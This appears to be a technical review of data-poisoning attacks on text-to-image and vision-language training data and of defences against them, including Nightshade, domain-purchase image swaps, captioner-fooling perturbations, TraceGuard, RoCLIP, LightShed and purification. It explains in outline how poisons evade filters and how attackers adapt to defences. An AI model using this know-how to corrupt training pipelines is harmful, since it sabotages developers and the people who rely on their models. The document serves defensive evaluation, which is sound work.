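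In their test with 1,000 swapped images, the researchers used a local copy of the data so that nobody else would download the poison. Among images hosted on domains that were for sale, they searched for captions that already contained a useful word, such as "apple". For each of ten words, they replaced the images with copies of a single unrelated picture. This changed a CLIP model's label for a chosen picture 60% of the time. They also replaced images that LAION had marked as unsafe with harmless pictures, keeping the original captions. Stable Diffusion's safety filter, which compares images with a list of forbidden concepts in CLIP's vector space, then rejected about nine in ten of those harmless pictures.

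This experiment shows that an attacker can get 1,000 badly mismatched pairs into training even though every original pair passed a similarity filter. It poisoned CLIP, not a text-to-image model, so it doesn't directly measure how many swapped images would make such a model draw cats when prompted for dogs.

To look for signs that someone had already done this, the researchers compared their own later downloads of LAION-400M with the CLIP vectors recorded at its release. About 175 million of its 408 million images had changed noticeably within months. They examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and none looked malicious. Because most changes on the web are innocent, a changed file is weak evidence of an attack.

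Checking each file's cryptographic hash is a strict solution, because the hash changes if any part of the file does. After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, released hashes. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the most popular download tool.

Requiring images to match their original hashes discards many harmless ones, because resizing or recompressing a picture also changes its hash. Of the 3.3 million images in the 2018 dataset Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Requiring a match would therefore discard 1.8 million available images. The maintainers of LAION-400M made the check optional, since many users would rather have the extra data.

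Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small edits, would save most of those images, but an attacker can design a picture to fool them.

The other obvious remedy is rescoring, in which the trainer runs the similarity filter again on the downloaded files. This keeps pictures that have only been resized, and it would probably have caught most of the swapped images in the experiment because they had nothing to do with their captions. It would do no better than the first filter against altered pictures that still fit their captions. A trainer could also use both methods, accepting every file whose hash matches and rescoring the rest.

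### A filter built for the attack

Shan and colleagues suggest that a trainer might catch more Nightshade images with a customised alignment model whose image encoder reacts to the perturbation much as the generator's does. Such a model would encode the poisoned dog photo as something like a cat, so the photo would score badly against the word "dog". Because the Nightshade method is public, the trainer could make as many poisoned images as needed for practice. Shan and colleagues left the idea to future work.

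The loss check already uses the generator's own features and did no better than CLIP, which is some reason for caution. A model trained to compare those features with captions might separate poison from noise better than raw loss does, but that is a guess.

Duan and colleagues found a related difficulty with their attack on preference training. Their poisoned images fit their prompts, so checking the pairs for consistency did not remove them. Blind relabelling gave the same choice of better picture as the attacker's 92% of the time. They also measured how far each poisoned image's vector lay from those of clean images. By this measure, a randomly chosen poisoned image looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one 81% of the time, but with the false-positive rate held to 1%, the check caught only 6.4% of the poison.

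### Comparing pairs across the whole dataset

Scoring one pair at a time can miss poisons because each one can look ordinary on its own. But a small set of poisons can change a model only if they push training in the same direction. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) looks for traces of this coordination in the dataset before anyone trains on it.

One of their measures takes an image, finds the ten most similar images in the dataset, and checks whether their captions resemble its own. Using $f$ and $g$ again for CLIP's two encoders, with every vector scaled to length 1, the measure for pair $i$ is

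$$\text{support}(i) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j \in N(i)} g(s_i)\cdot g(s_j),$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of the ten images closest to $f(x_i)$. For a normal dog photo, the nearest images are mostly other dogs with captions about dogs, so support is high. A deer captioned "truck" sits among deer in one space and among trucks in the other, so its support is low. Another measure runs the comparison in the opposite direction, from captions to images. The remaining four look for other disagreements between the two neighbourhoods, for phrases that recur across many captions, and for phrases whose removal would make a caption fit its neighbours better.

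Any one of these measures can flag a pair that is unusual but harmless. TraceGuard therefore combines them into five rankings and counts how many place a pair in the top 10%. It looks for a group of pairs with clearly higher counts than the rest, then adjusts that group, for example by adding pairs that share a rare phrase with it. The defender doesn't need to know how much poison there is.

Li and colleagues tested this on 19 attack set-ups. The table compares TraceGuard with a plain CLIP score filter on six of them. The attacks labelled CLIP or VLM target the training of those models.

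| Attack | Aimed at | CLIP score: poison removed | TraceGuard: poison removed | TraceGuard: clean data removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | CLIP | 100% | 100% | 4.8% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | CLIP | 94% | 91% | 4.1% |
| BadCLIP++ | CLIP | 26% | 100% | 4.7% |
| C² Attack | CLIP | 1% | 100% | 4.0% |
| Shadowcast | VLM | 0% | 100% | 7.4% |
| MP-Nav | VLM | 0% | 100% | 4.5% |
| Average of all 19 | – | 37% | 98% | 5.4% |

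The CLIP filter removes 37% of the poison on average, but the rate for almost every attack is far from that average. The filter catches nearly all the poison when the caption is false and almost none when the image and caption are a plausible pair. Shan and colleagues found a similar but smaller gap between dirty-label poison and Nightshade.

In 13 of the 19 cases, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time after a model was trained on the filtered data. TraceGuard did worst against ToxicTextCLIP, where it removed 91% of the poison but the attack's success rate still went from 93% to 94%. In a separate run, removing only the poisons that TraceGuard had found left the success rate at 79%, while removing every poison brought it below 2%. Removing more than 90% of the poison can therefore be useless if the attacker starts with enough, and Nightshade still works after losing 47% of its poison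 for the same reason.

None of the 19 attacks targets a text-to-image model, and the results may not carry over to one. TraceGuard measures images with CLIP, which places a Nightshade photo of a dog among other dog photos, and the photo's caption sits among other dog captions. Because the two neighbourhoods agree, TraceGuard may find little to flag. Shadowcast is the best counterexample, since its captions are also true and TraceGuard caught all of it. But in Shadowcast's original test, the poisons described one person or object in a set of about 3,500 descriptions. A cluster of dog captions would not stand out in a web crawl, where "dog" is a common word.

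A variant could replace CLIP's image vectors with the generator's features, where the poisoned dog images should lie close to pictures of cats. This might work, but an encoder like $\Phi$ is designed to reconstruct pictures, so its nearest neighbours may match in colour and layout more than in subject.

Other results also limit what a builder of web datasets could expect from TraceGuard. It missed the BadCLIP++ poison at all four rates below 5% that Li and colleagues tried, and 100 Nightshade images in an update of 100,000 pairs are only 0.1%. An attacker who knew the method could reduce its recall by varying the wording. For one attack on image retrieval, two alternative phrasings brought recall down to 13%. When there was no poison, TraceGuard still discarded 5% to 10% of datasets from a single source and 20% of a mixed one, and web crawls are always mixed.

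### Giving each image a different caption

Some defences leave the poison in the dataset and try to break the link between each image and its caption during training. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) proposes one such method, RoCLIP, for training CLIP itself. RoCLIP keeps a large, changing pool of captions. Every few passes through the data, it trains on each image with the caption from the pool that is most similar to the image, instead of the image's own caption.

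RoCLIP works because CLIP learns true pairs faster than false ones. Early in training, a normal photo of a deer is already close to captions about deer, so RoCLIP can replace its caption with a suitable one from the pool. A poisoned deer photo whose caption mentions a truck isn't yet close to captions about trucks, so it usually gets a different caption, which keeps CLIP from learning the false link. In Yang and colleagues' own test, RoCLIP cut the success rate of targeted poisoning from 93.75% to 12.5%.

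Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, think that RoCLIP's matching is too coarse, because it compares one vector for the whole image with one for the whole caption. Their method, OTCCLIP, compares patches of the image with individual words. If $S_{uv}$ is the similarity between patch $u$ and word $v$, the cost of matching them is $1 - S_{uv}$, and the program looks for the cheapest way to match everything:

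$$\min_{T}\ \sum_{u,v} T_{uv}\,(1 - S_{uv}).$$

$T_{uv}$ is the share of the total weight that goes from patch $u$ to word $v$, and the plan has to use up the weight of every patch and every word. (The full version adds a term that makes the calculation faster.) For example, an image might have two patches, a dog and a beach, each with half of the weight. For a caption with the words "dog" and "beach", the natural matches might have mismatches of 0.1 and 0.2, for a total of $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.15$. For "truck" and "road", every match has a high mismatch and the lowest total might be 0.7, so the image gets the first caption.

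Zhang and colleagues tested targeted poisoning on a million image-caption pairs. The attack succeeded 93.75% of the time without a defence, 56.25% with RoCLIP and 0% with OTCCLIP. They acknowledge that OTCCLIP's matching takes extra time and computation, which could be a problem for very large datasets.

RoCLIP's 56.25% here is much higher than the 12.5% in its own paper. All of these percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each test used 16 target images. If so, the two figures represent nine images and two, and small differences in set-up could explain some of the gap. Results on newer attacks conflict even more. *ToxicTextCLIP* reports that its attack succeeds 71% of the time against RoCLIP, while Li and colleagues found that RoCLIP lowered the same attack's success by 93 points. They also found that, on one attack, RoCLIP reduced the model's performance on ordinary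 tasks by 59 points, while TraceGuard reduced it by half a point and gave nearly the same protection.

Both methods were designed for CLIP training, and their developers tested them only on it. Both also rely on the poisoned image and its caption matching poorly. A Nightshade photo of a dog would probably be paired with another caption about a dog, because CLIP identifies the image as a dog. A text-to-image model trained on the new pair would still associate the word "dog" with the features of a cat.

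## Does rewriting the captions remove the poison?

Recaptioning removes most dirty-label poison, because a VLM replaces the false caption with a description of what the image shows. It hardly affects Nightshade, whose captions are already true. Recaptioning also creates a new weakness, because a perturbed image can make the VLM write a false caption.

### Why developers rewrite captions

Web captions are often short, and many describe the surrounding page more than the image. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the industry has therefore standardised on using VLMs to write new, detailed captions. *GPIC* (2026), a collection of 100 million images for training image generators, doesn't use alt-text. Merchant and colleagues add that web captions lack a common structure. In their tests, models fine-tuned on captions with a fixed order (subject, setting,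 aesthetics, camera) followed prompts better than models fine-tuned on the same sentences in random order.

Rewriting captions takes little compute compared with training an image model. Captioning all of GPIC with a small open VLM took about 1,500 H100 hours, about 1% of the GPU time that Stable Diffusion 1.4 took to train on older cards. Some developers generate several captions per image. *i1* (2026), an open recipe for text-to-image models, uses five because controlled tests showed that this improved the model, especially when images were scarce.

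Wu and colleagues, in their study of adversarial mislabeling, reviewed the documentation of 13 text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2024. For three of them (SDXL, Lumina-T2X and FLUX), they found nothing concrete about the training data or captions. Nine of the remaining ten explicitly used images from the internet. The two oldest of the ten, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, were trained on web captions. The other eight, starting with DALL-E 3 in 2023, used captions written by a VLM. OpenAI and Google used their own captioning models, and the other developers used public ones, which an attacker can download and study.

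### The web captions that survive

Newer reports confirm that VLM captions are standard, but some developers also keep the web captions. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on about 3 billion images from Re-LAION, DataComp and other public collections. A VLM captions the images at up to three lengths, and when an image also has an original caption, training uses the original 20% of the time. A cat photo with the web caption "a photo of a dog" would therefore still be paired with that caption one time in five, and with a VLM caption describing a cat the rest of the time.

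*Nucleus-Image* (2026) combines recaptioning with a similarity score. The developers compute a CLIP-based score for each web caption, keep the caption if the score is above 0.65, and have a VLM write a new one if it is below 0.30. In between, the VLM works from both the image and the old text, and the old text stays in the dataset as an alternative. (These scores are probably on a different scale from LAION's. In DataComp's pool, only 10% of pairs scored above 0.325 on the smaller CLIP, so a threshold of 0.65 would keep almost no web captions.)

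This arrangement should catch the crudest false captions, but it could help Nightshade, because it replaces the caption of a low-scoring pair and can keep the image. An ordinary similarity filter removes about half of the Nightshade images. With recaptioning, those images could stay in the dataset with new captions that would probably contain the word "dog".

Rewriting captions also protects less well against false names, because VLMs often can't supply names and developers like Qwen-Image's have to trust the web text for them. There are usually few clean images to outweigh a false caption. *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes a way to rely less on the web text. One program reads any writing in the image, another identifies characters, landmarks, brands and artworks, and the VLM uses their results when it writes the caption. The developers then compare the names in the caption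 with the names the programs found, and keep only images that pass this check.

### Three poisons in one captioning pipeline

The table shows three attempts to turn dogs into cats, assuming the developer discards all web captions. The first two rows show the poisons from earlier sections, and the third shows the kind Wu and colleagues introduced.

| Poison | What a person sees | Web caption | VLM's caption | What the generator learns |
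|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | a cat | "a dog" | "a cat" | cats are cats |
| Clean-label (Nightshade) | a dog | "a dog" | "a dog" | dogs have cat features |
| Adversarial mislabeling | a cat | anything | "a dog" | dogs look like cats |

Shan and colleagues deleted every caption in a poisoned dataset, including those of the clean images, and used BLIP to write new ones. They then used the new pairs to train LD-CC from scratch and to continue training SDXL. Nightshade's attack success rate fell by less than 6 percentage points on both models.

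BLIP's captions for the poisoned images often contained the target concept or a related one. Shan and colleagues had expected this, since most captioning models build on alignment models like CLIP, which the perturbation barely affects. A more accurate captioner wouldn't help, because "a dog" is already the right caption for a picture of a dog. Only a caption that described the hidden features would make the pair harmless, but no developer wants a captioner that labels a picture of a dog as a cat.

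BLIP, the captioner in that test, writes a short phrase, while current VLMs can write a paragraph about the dog, the sand, the light and the boat in the background. Nightshade's poisoner picks captions that concentrate on one word, so long captions might weaken the attack. But replacing the poisoner's captions with BLIP's had little effect on the attack, and developers still mix in short captions. In GPIC, 90% of captions are short or medium.

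Wu and colleagues suggest a different limit, that clean-label poison made for one model probably has little effect on others. This is hard to reconcile with the results in Nightshade, which several of the same researchers worked on, where poison made on one model succeeded at least 72% of the time on another. But those tests predate FLUX.2, whose image encoder both MOSS-Image and LLaDA-Image use, so they don't show how well older poison would work on these models.

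Training without captions may not remove the problem either. Chen and colleagues trained LLaDA-Image mostly on images alone. A frozen VLM encodes an image with some parts hidden, and the generator learns to produce the full image from that encoding instead of from a caption. For a Nightshade image, the VLM would presumably encode a dog, while the generator's target would be features close to a cat's, the same mismatch as with captions. This is an inference, since Chen and colleagues did not study poisoning. Their early training also uses random crops, which might weaken a perturbation computed for the whole picture.

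### Making the captioner write the false caption

In adversarial mislabeling, the poisoner starts with an ordinary image of the destination concept, such as a cat, and perturbs it until a VLM's image encoder produces features close to those of a dog photo. The VLM then describes a dog, although a person still sees a cat. The generator therefore trains on a dirty-label pair, a cat picture with a dog caption, even though nobody posted a false caption. Shadowcast uses the same kind of image to corrupt a VLM during training, whereas adversarial mislabeling leaves an already trained VLM unchanged and damages the model that trains on its captions.

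Wu and colleagues tested three public VLMs that developers have used for captioning: LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM. They took images from LAION-Aesthetic and from Photo-Concept-Bucket, a collection of detailed photographs, and picked 25 pairs of common concepts from each. They counted an image as miscaptioned only if the caption named the target concept, didn't name what the image showed, and matched a photo of the target better than it matched the original image.

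By this standard, the VLMs miscaptioned 71% to 73% of the LAION images and 89% to 93% of the others. Wu and colleagues suspect that the rate is lower for LAION because many of its images show one object against a plain background, which leaves less room to hide a perturbation.

The false captions were about as long as ordinary ones. Changing the captioning prompt didn't help, since CogVLM's captions stayed close to the target with all five prompts Wu and colleagues tried. Several captions per image would therefore probably give little protection if they all came from one VLM, which could make the same mistake each time.

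The researchers then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and FLUX further on data that included the miscaptioned images from Photo-Concept-Bucket. They compared these images with ordinary dirty-label pairs, which were unaltered images that they had falsely captioned themselves.

| Model | Success with miscaptioned images | Success with ordinary dirty-label pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 95% | 85% |
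| SDXL | 94% | 93% |
| FLUX | 99% | 100% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the perturbed images are generally the stronger poison, perhaps because they cause larger errors during training and so larger updates. The evidence comes mainly from Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the perturbed images were more effective with every VLM and both datasets, though sometimes by only one percentage point. SDXL and FLUX showed practically no difference. Each figure is based on 250 generated images, 10 for each of 25 concepts, so a one-point gap is a difference of two or three images.

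### How much of the training data was poison

Each poisoned concept in these runs had 125 miscaptioned images. Smaller doses also worked on Stable Diffusion 2.1, with success rates of 58% for 25 images and 82% for 50, compared with 9% for a clean model. These numbers look similar to Nightshade's, but the training sets were much smaller. The researchers poisoned 25 concepts at once, so 3,125 of the 12,500 training pairs, or 25%, were poison.

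That left 9,375 clean pairs for everything the model had to learn in the update. A concept that appeared in 1% of them would have only 94 clean pairs against 125 poisons. Such a large share of poison could also damage the model more generally, which could raise the success rate because it counts any image that the classifier doesn't recognise as the target. General damage can't be the whole explanation, though, because Wu and colleagues report that the images often showed the intended destination concept.

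The run from scratch is a better guide to what might happen with a larger dataset. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on about 500,000 pairs, including 500 miscaptioned images for each of 25 concepts. These images made up 2.5% of the data, and the success rate was 97%. This was a single run with one VLM, and 2.5% is far more than anyone is known to have placed in a web crawl. Poisoning one concept with 500 images would take 0.1% of that dataset, but the study didn't test a single concept alone.

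Evidence from a different problem suggests that the share matters. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same text-to-image model on datasets with different amounts of violent, sexual and otherwise unsafe images. With 96,000 unsafe images among 7.9 million, a safety classifier flagged 20.6% of the model's output. With the same 96,000 among 1 million, it flagged 26.2%. When they shrank the dataset to 1 million but kept the unsafe share at the original 1.2%, the rate barely changed, at 21.5%.

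If mislabeled images behave the same way, 125 of them would have much less effect among millions of pairs than among 12,500. But the comparison is only suggestive because, unlike the poison, the unsafe images covered nine broad categories and weren't designed to change the meaning of one word.

In every poisoning run, Wu and colleagues also used only images that had already fooled the captioner. An attacker who couldn't check this would need to post 135 to 176 images to get 125 miscaptioned ones, at the rates the team measured and assuming a crawler collected every image.

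### Captioners the attacker cannot inspect

A poison made for one VLM fooled another less than 1% of the time, so Wu and colleagues built a stronger version designed to transfer between models. LLaVA miscaptioned 73% of these images and BLIP-3 81%, but CogVLM only 19%. This is probably because CogVLM's image encoder differs more from those used to make the poison.

They also tried the stronger version on two commercial captioning services. Microsoft's Azure AI miscaptioned 42% of the images and Google's Vertex AI 45%. When the researchers trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on only the miscaptioned images, the attack success rate was 82% with Microsoft's captions and 73% with Google's. A real attacker could select images this way, because anyone can pay for captions and see which images work. But the researchers tested only four pairs of concepts, chosen because they had worked best earlier.

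These results show that keeping a captioner private doesn't make it safe. We can't tell from them how often the captioners in the newest reports would fail, because Wu and colleagues didn't test gemma4, which MOSS-Image uses, or the two recent Qwen models that LLaDA-Image uses. CogVLM's 19% shows that the choice of encoder can matter a lot.

Wu and colleagues reported their findings to both companies. Microsoft replied that the work had no security impact. The researchers have published code for the basic attack and plan to release Hemlock, a tool for artists.

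### Checking the new captions against the images

Similarity filters are good at finding a picture of a cat with a caption about a dog. But developers who run the filter only on web captions, as Qwen-Image's do, would miss this mismatch in a rewritten caption.

Wu and colleagues tested scoring the pairs after captioning. A CLIP score threshold set to discard 5% of clean pairs removed all of the basic attack's poison. A similar filter was far less effective against Nightshade.

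Three other filters removed much less of the poison at the same 5% false-positive rate. Filtering out pairs with high training loss removed 45%, which would leave about 69 of 125 poison images, more than the 50 that were enough for 82% success on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Filters for poor image quality and poor caption quality removed only 6% and 1%, since the images look fine and the captions read normally.

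A trainer can also try to prevent the false caption by having the VLM caption a slightly degraded copy of each image, then pairing that caption with the original image. The degradation disrupts the perturbation but leaves the cat recognisable.

| Change to the copy | Images still miscaptioned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 4% |
| Blur | 11% | 9% |
| Random noise | 26% | 58% |

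JPEG compression takes little compute and stopped the basic attack completely. If 26% of 125 poisoned images still get a false caption after random noise is added, about 33 poisons remain, enough for the attack to succeed more than half of the time. These defenses probably wouldn't stop Nightshade, because Nightshade doesn't fool the captioner and training still uses the original image. These results, like those for the filters, come from CogVLM and the four pairs of concepts on which the attack worked best.

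Attackers who know about these defences can adapt to them. In Wu and colleagues' tests, adapting raised miscaptioning after JPEG compression to 89% and cut the similarity filter's recall to 6%. The filter also removed only 13% of the images made to fool commercial captioners, although the researchers hadn't designed those images to pass it. They attribute this low rate to their method for making the poison transfer. A simpler explanation may be that they computed the poison on CLIP-type encoders, so it probably fooled the filter's encoder too.

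A useful check needs an image encoder that doesn't make the same mistakes as the captioner's. Chen and colleagues check their captions, but they use one of the two VLMs that wrote them. If that VLM mistakes a perturbed cat for a dog when writing, it may well do so again when checking. HunyuanImage's separate programs are more independent, but they look for written text and named things, and its report doesn't describe a similar check for ordinary objects such as cats.

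### What the stronger defences cost

Wu and colleagues tried two defences that need more resources against the adapted poison. The first uses several captioners, as Nvidia does for its SANA model. Three VLMs each caption the image, and the trainer picks one caption, favouring those with high CLIP scores. When the trainer always picked the highest score, 99% of the poisoned images got a false caption, and the attack succeeded 84% of the time. Choosing more randomly reduced these figures to 38% and 60%. More captioners therefore help only if the trainer can choose reliably between their captions, and the false captions tended to get higher CLIP scores.

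The second defence, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, ideally along with the perturbation. The trainer has to apply it to every image because they don't know which ones are poisoned. After purification, only 1.7% of the poisoned images still got the false caption.

But DiffPure also removed details that the VLM needed to describe clean images. The average CLIP score between the new captions and the original images fell from 0.31 to 0.24. With a threshold of 0.20, the trainer would have to discard more than a quarter of the dataset. Wu and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on clean images with captions the VLM wrote after DiffPure. When they prompted it for two small birds on rocks by the sea, the picture had no birds.

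DiffPure is also slow. Purifying 50,000 images took more than 26 days on one graphics card, or about 45 seconds per image. At that speed, a collection the size of GPIC would take about 1.25 million GPU hours, roughly 800 times as long as captioning it. Wu and colleagues used an older card, which explains part of that gap, but even on a much faster card, purification would take far longer than the captioning it is meant to protect.

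## Can altered images be detected or cleaned?

Detection works well against the public version of Nightshade. In its developers' tests, LightShed, a program trained on the output of tools like Nightshade, flagged almost every Nightshade image, while a similarity filter caught only about half. The evidence on cleaning is weaker because researchers have tested most cleaning methods on tools that block style copying or photo editing rather than on Nightshade.

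### How LightShed finds a perturbation

LightShed looks for traces of the poisoning tool in the image and, unlike a similarity filter, does not use the caption. Nightshade is free to download, so anyone can run it on thousands of clean pictures and subtract each original from its altered copy to get the perturbation $\delta$. A defender can therefore produce as many examples of $\delta$ as they want.

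*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) used such examples to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a smaller set of numbers and builds an output from them. An autoencoder ordinarily reconstructs the image, but this one learns to reconstruct only the perturbation. This is possible because, although the perturbations look different from image to image, "it's still the same process that is applied", according to Foerster, quoted in Fast Company Middle East.

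The program then has to decide whether it has found anything. Call the rebuilt perturbation $\hat\delta$. LightShed computes its Shannon entropy, a measure of how varied the values are:

$$H(\hat\delta) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of pixels with the value $k$. If the autoencoder finds nothing and returns a blank map, every pixel has the same value and the entropy is 0. If 1% of the pixels have one other value, the entropy is already about 0.08 (with logarithms to base 2). LightShed flags an image when the entropy is above roughly 0.07, according to Martin and colleagues, and cleans it by subtracting $\hat\delta$.

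Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed flagged 99.98% of Nightshade images, missing one in 5,000, and passed 100% of clean ones. If the 99.98% is a simple count, the test included at least 4,000 Nightshade images, since a single miss among fewer would round to a lower percentage.

LightShed misses about 1 in 5,000 Nightshade images, so an attacker would have to post about 500,000 to get 100 past it, compared with about 190 to get 100 past the similarity filter. But LightShed was trained on Nightshade's output, so this figure applies only to a tool the defender already has. Foerster and colleagues also report success against Glaze, and say that a single model can recognise the perturbations of several tools.

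### Why the perturbations are recognisable

Martin and colleagues ran LightShed, without retraining it, on four versions of each of nine pictures: clean, treated with Glaze, treated with Nightshade, and treated with Nightshade and then Glaze. They also used Fourier analysis, which separates a picture into coarse and fine patterns running in different directions, to see where Glaze and Nightshade had each made changes.

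The perturbations followed the edges and shading of the picture underneath, whereas random noise would have spread evenly over all directions. Nightshade strengthened both the broadest patterns and the finest detail, while Glaze's changes were smoother. Because the perturbations follow the picture, they can be partly predicted from it, which helps explain how an autoencoder can rebuild them without seeing the original.

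In another test, they added each of six kinds of noise, including perturbations from the two tools, to one clean picture through six masks at eight strengths. This made 288 test images, 48 for each kind of noise. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Noise added to the picture | Average entropy of what LightShed rebuilt | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nightshade | 1.27 | 45 of 48 |
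| Glaze | 0.91 | 24 of 48 |
| Nightshade, then Glaze | 2.46 | 48 of 48 |
| Random noise | 2.42 | 37 of 48 |
| Random noise, enlarged 2 times | 0.16 | 20 of 48 |
| Random noise, enlarged 4 times | 0.002 | 0 of 48 |

The December 2025 study presents the first two rows as detection rates for images straight from the tools, but a later workshop paper by Martin, Chan and Ma, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Training-Time Image Protection in Diffusion Models*, attributes them to the mask experiment. They are therefore rates for partly hidden and often faint perturbations on a single picture, so the 94% for Nightshade doesn't contradict the 99.98% from LightShed's own test.

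Applying both Nightshade and Glaze made the perturbation easier to find. LightShed flagged all 48 images, and the average entropy was almost twice as high as for Nightshade alone. The illustrator Mignon Zakuga runs each piece through Nightshade and then Glaze, the same order as in the study. This may give her two kinds of protection, but it probably also makes her images easier to detect.

LightShed also flagged most of the images with ordinary random noise, which no protection tool had made, so it might flag some grainy photographs or noisy scans. It flagged none of the images whose noise was enlarged the most, which suggests that it can miss patterns unlike those it trained on.

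In the workshop paper, Martin and colleagues also tried an artificial perturbation that varied more within and between images. LightShed detected it less often than Nightshade's but more often than Glaze's. The artificial perturbation didn't carry any concept, so the test can't show whether a working poison could take the same form. They limit their conclusions to detectors that, like LightShed, rebuild the perturbation.

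### Cleaning without knowing the tool

Most other cleaning methods don't need examples from the tool. They pass the picture through a model that has learned what ordinary pictures look like. Ideally, the model reproduces the dog and leaves out the perturbation.

*IMPRESS* relies on the fact that a perturbed picture often changes when a model like Stable Diffusion encodes and decodes it. To clean a protected picture, the method searches for a similar-looking one that stays almost unchanged when encoded and decoded. The Glaze team replied in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023) that such cleaning had little effect for artists other than famous historical ones already in the model's original training data.

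*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando et al., 2024) tested that objection with a simpler method, noisy upscaling. This method adds random noise to the protected picture, then runs it through an upscaler, a model that enlarges pictures and fills in detail. Because the upscaler was trained on pictures with random noise, it removes the added noise and much of the protective perturbation with it. Glaze's developers had tried JPEG compression followed by the same upscaler, but the upscaler magnifies compression artefacts.

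The researchers protected pictures by five historical and five contemporary artists with Glaze, Mist or Anti-DreamBooth, which is designed to prevent fake pictures of a particular person. They cleaned the pictures and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 pictures by each artist. Paid annotators then compared the resulting imitations with ones made from unprotected art. If cleaning worked perfectly, the annotators would prefer each kind half of the time.

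With noisy upscaling, the median artist's score was above 40% for all three tools. The method worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%). This answers the Glaze team's objection to *IMPRESS*, at least for this method. Annotators preferred 30% of the imitations made from Glaze-protected art even when the art had not been cleaned. Hönig and colleagues attribute this to small differences between their fine-tuning program and the one Glaze's developers used.

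The annotators weren't artists, who might have noticed more. Most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses.

### Asking an image model to remove the noise

Newer image models can clean altered images when given a written instruction. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving protected pictures to models such as FLUX and GPT-4o with prompts like "Denoise the image". The tests covered six schemes: a defence against face manipulation, a tool for tracing misused pictures, three watermarks, and Mist.

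For Mist, they cleaned photos of cats, used textual inversion to learn a new "word" from each group of five, and generated pictures with it. In more than 80% of pairs, participants rated pictures generated from GPT-4o's cleaned photos as better depictions of a cat than pictures generated from photos that had never been protected. This suggests GPT-4o did more than restore the originals. It probably redrew the cats to look cleaner and more typical, which might suit someone who wants a picture of a cat but not someone trying to copy one artist's brushwork.

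The same study concluded that LightShed's cleaning fails to remove Mist. Participants preferred the pictures made from unprotected photos to those made from LightShed's output in over 85% of pairs. But they showed no significant preference between unprotected photos and uncleaned Mist-protected ones. Either Mist did little visible harm in this test, or the test was too small to detect it, with only about 20 pairs for each comparison. LightShed may have damaged the pictures itself, so the first result is better evidence that its output was poor than that Mist's protection survived.

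Pleimling and colleagues also tested whether a protection tool could prepare for this kind of cleaning. They built the cleaning model into the face-manipulation defence so that each step in computing the perturbation would account for it. The protection then survived cleaning on only about 3 of 17 images.

Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Purify Once, Edit Freely* why it helps to clean an image with a different model from the one used to protect it. The protector computes a perturbation against one model. A model with another design may respond to it only weakly, so when it redraws the picture, it reproduces the visible content but not the perturbation. Their cleaner, EditorClean, adds a little noise and has such a model reconstruct the image. They trained it on unprotected public pictures.

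Tests of EditorClean covered 2,100 editing tasks and six protections against AI editing. They compared an edit of each cleaned picture with the same edit of the unprotected original. Cleaning raised PSNR, which measures how closely two pictures match pixel by pixel, by 3 to 6 decibels, so the squared error fell to between a half and a quarter of what it was without cleaning. FID, which compares whole sets of images, improved by 50% to 70%.

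| Cleaning method | Protections tested | Nightshade? |
|---|---|---|
| LightShed | Glaze, Nightshade and others | Yes |
| Noisy upscaling | Glaze, Mist, Anti-DreamBooth | No |
| Off-the-shelf image models | Mist, face protection, tracing, watermarks | No |
| EditorClean | Mist and five other protections against editing | No |

General cleaning might well work on Nightshade, whose perturbation also targets an image encoder. But Nightshade poisons carried over well from one model to another, while EditorClean depends on perturbations carrying over badly. These findings are compatible because Shan and colleagues trained models directly on the altered images, without having another model redraw them first.

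Someone mimicking an artist's style can look at the output and try another cleaning method if the first fails, but a developer training a base model has to clean enough poisoned images that too few remain to corrupt the model. If an attacker posts 300 images and cleaning fails on a third of them, 100 are left, which was enough to corrupt a concept in Shan and colleagues' tests.

### A protection built to survive cleaning

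In *BlurGuard*, Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) argue that protective perturbations are easy to remove because they contain too much fine detail for a natural picture. A person doesn't notice the excess, but a cleaning model smooths it away. BlurGuard divides the picture into regions, such as a face and the sky behind it, and blurs the perturbation by a different amount in each. This is meant to keep the altered picture's balance of coarse and fine patterns close to the original's.

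Kim and colleagues compared BlurGuard with four other protections against editing: PhotoGuard, Mist, AdvDM and SDS. They applied seven cleaning methods to each image and counted only the result of the method that weakened the protection most. FID here measures how much edits of the protected images differ from edits of the originals, so a higher number means stronger protection.

| Protection | FID before cleaning | FID after the most effective cleaning | Share kept |
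|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 202 | 92 | 46% |
| AdvDM | 256 | 98 | 38% |
| Mist | 234 | 91 | 39% |
| SDS | 189 | 91 | 48% |
| BlurGuard | 116 | 108 | 93% |

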